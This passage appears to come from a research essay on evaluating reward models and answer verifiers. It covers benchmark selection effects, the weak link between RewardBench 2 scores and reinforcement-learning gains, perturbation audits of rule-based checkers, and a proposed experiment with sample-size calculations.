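Selecting examples for a test can remove the hardest errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the factuality answers, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of examples on which the two disagreed. If both models labelled a false answer accurate, the test would have counted it as accurate. For the mathematics questions, a majority vote among strong models chose the reference answer, and people then checked every example. If most of the models made the same mistake, it would have become the reference answer, and the human check should then have removed the question. The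 remaining errors are therefore mostly ones that other models detected or avoided.

*ProcessBench* discarded about 30% of its solutions because human experts couldn't agree on them. Among the solutions it kept from its hardest source, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the error-free ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. The discarded solutions therefore probably included many subtle errors.

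*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a hard test built from natural answers that split five strong verifiers three to two. The best accuracy on it was about 72%, compared with 95.8% on the ordinary test. But the hard test excludes any error that all five verifiers accepted.

Judges with similar average scores can also differ widely on particular kinds of error. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) creates faulty formal proofs in five ways. GPT-5.2 and CompassJudger-14B, a model trained as a judge, average 37.2% and 35.2% across the five. GPT-5.2 scores between 26% and 46% on each, while CompassJudger-14B scores 100% on proofs with injected Python code and 2% on wordy incorrect proofs. The choice of judge would therefore depend on whether the policy tends to write wordy incorrect proofs or to insert Python code.

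### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

Benchmark scores can predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the small open policy Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between the *RewardBench 2* score and average accuracy was 0.87. They chose a weak policy because stronger ones got too many of the 16 answers right to show differences between reward models. The result is therefore weak evidence about strong policies, or about questions on which all 16 answers share an error.

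Scores were much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same starting policy separately with each of 17 reward models. Before training, that policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks used to judge the trained policies.

| Reward models | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own model family | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
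| 3 deliberately poor ones from that family | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 2 from that family, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 built on a different Llama model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The last group scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, yet training with them barely improved the policy. The benchmark identified very poor reward models, but among the nine in the first row, a higher score brought no clear benefit. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), even found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training.

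*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models with nearly equal scores on *RewardBench 2*, Qwen3-14B (87.9) and RRM-32B (88.5). A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained on Qwen3-14B's judgements, but its performance collapsed when trained on RRM-32B's, although the reward rose in both runs. When the reward models chose the right answer, RRM-32B's reasons failed to match the reference reasons 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a reward model preferred the more sympathetic reply to an upset person, but only because it used bullet points. A comparison of two models can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged the match.

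Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Another reward model stood in for true quality. Their theory suggests one reason for the weak link. In a simplified policy, training raises or lowers an answer's underlying score (its logit) at a rate of

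probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 90% of the time (reward 0.8), the right answer 1% of the time (reward 1), and various other bad answers 9% of the time (reward −1). The average reward is 0.64. Training reinforces each answer at a rate equal to its probability times its reward above that average, which is 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144 for the common wrong answer and 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036 for the right one. The reward model ranks the two correctly, so ranking accuracy would show no error, but training initially reinforces the wrong answer 40 times as strongly and the right answer becomes rarer.

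Shang and colleagues therefore tried a measure that ignores misrankings if the bad answers score below the policy's average reward, since training tends to make such answers rarer. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement didn't reach 0.4. Weighting the examples by the policy's probabilities didn't consistently help.

### Certifying a verifier's errors without a judge

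Any such test also needs reliable labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids human labelling by altering answers in ways whose effect is known in advance. Some changes keep the meaning, such as adding a full stop after a correct formula, and a verifier that rejects the result has raised a false alarm. Others alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, and a verifier that accepts the result has missed an error.

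The September 2026 audit applied 43 such changes to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four rule-based programs that compare an answer with a key. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers they were designed to handle. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one program's failures. Another program accepted 87.3% and returned no verdict on the rest, so it never wrongly rejected an answer.

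That last program also had a fault that depended on the size of the correct number. It allowed a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Its overall acceptance rate for off-by-one answers, 16.0%, doesn't show this pattern and depends on how many large numbers the test contains.

Xin didn't test learned reward models, but the method could extend to them, for example as the reformatting test suggested earlier for process reward models. It would not measure how often reward models catch natural errors, because the wrong answers are artificial.

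### Collecting and sorting a policy's own errors

To settle whether reward models catch these errors, researchers would start with questions that have checkable answers. The policy would answer each question 16 times, and the researchers would keep one answer per question. They would label a wrong answer "repeated" if all 16 answers match it and "varying" if no more than eight do. They would sort right answers the same way.

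The answer key needs checking too, especially where the policy always disagrees with it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited cases that physics benchmarks had counted as model errors and traced 63% of them to flaws in the benchmarks. Suppose a policy is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 30 others. The policy then appears to make 80 errors, and a perfect reward model would appear to catch only 50 of them, or 62.5%. Experts who don't know the reward model's scores should therefore check every apparent error and a sample of the apparently right answers.

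To test the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers could train two reward models that differ only in whether their training data cover a given subject. The same answers would then be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other, so differences in difficulty couldn't explain a gap in how well the two models catch errors. Researchers could do the same with a style of writing, such as long reasoning with false starts. The effect of confidence is harder to isolate because the errors a model repeats and the errors that vary come from different questions, which may not be equally difficult. Comparing questions that other models solve about equally often would reduce this problem.

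This gives four cells, with repeated or varying errors in familiar or unfamiliar text. In each cell, the researchers choose the cutoff that rejects 5% of the right answers and measure the catch rate. A reward model that scores answers at random would catch 5% of errors in every cell. A shared cutoff could mislead, because a reward model that gives all unfamiliar text low scores would seem to catch more errors there. The researchers should still report results with a shared cutoff, since in real use the cell an answer belongs to may be unknown.

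### How many errors the test needs

The usual standard is a 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. To tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 70%, each cell needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353 errors

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and power. Four cells therefore need about 1,400 errors if each reward model's cells contain separate answers. Using the same answers for both reward models reduces the number to collect.

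| Difference to detect | Errors per cell |
|---|---|
| 60% against 80% | about 80 |
| 60% against 70% | about 350 |
| 60% against 65% | about 1,470 |

The test needs about 700 errors for each combination of confidence and familiarity to show that confidence changes the catch rate by 10 percentage points more for unfamiliar text than for familiar text, because that comparison combines the uncertainty of four catch rates.

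Finding enough repeated errors may take the most effort. If a policy gets 10% of questions wrong and repeats a fifth of those errors, only 2% of questions yield one. Collecting 353 repeated errors would then take about 17,650 questions, or twice as many if the familiar and unfamiliar cells use different questions. *RewardBench 2* has only 475 factuality questions.

### Comparing when to check

The other half of the experiment measures whether checking during generation leads to better final answers. The policy answers the questions again under four conditions: no check, one check at the end, checks at fixed intervals, and checks where next-token entropy is high. Every condition gets the same total computation, including the computation used to run the reward model. Without checks, the policy can use that share to generate more answers and take a majority vote.

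The two conditions with checks during generation should use the same average number of checks, so that they differ only in where the checks occur. All the checking conditions should use the same reward model, the same number of retries and the same rule for withholding an answer. The final judgement must come from the audited key or from experts, never from the reward model that guided the policy.

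The no-check condition is essential because some errors disappear by chance. If a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, a fresh attempt will correct 40% of its earlier wrong answers to that question without any checking. The test must also include the questions the policy originally answered correctly, because checking can lead it to replace right answers with wrong ones. For each error, researchers should record whether the reward model flagged it, whether the policy then changed its answer and whether the new answer was right.

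Different results would support different answers:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Similar catch rates in all four cells | Neither confidence nor unfamiliarity matters much for this reward model |
| Lower catch rates for repeated errors, even in familiar text | The reward model tends to share the policy's mistakes |
| Lower catch rates only in unfamiliar text | Gaps in the reward model's training data are the main problem |
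| Checks during generation beat a final check on repeated errors | Checking segment by segment helps with confident errors |
| They beat it only on varying errors | Such checks mostly help the policy find answers it already sometimes gives |
| High-entropy points beat fixed intervals | The position of the checks matters as well as their number |

The test needs to define how large a difference between catch rates still counts as "similar." With 353 separate errors per cell and catch rates of 60% to 70%, the 95% confidence interval for a difference extends about 7 points either way. A measured difference of zero would therefore rule out a 10-point gap but not a 5-point one.
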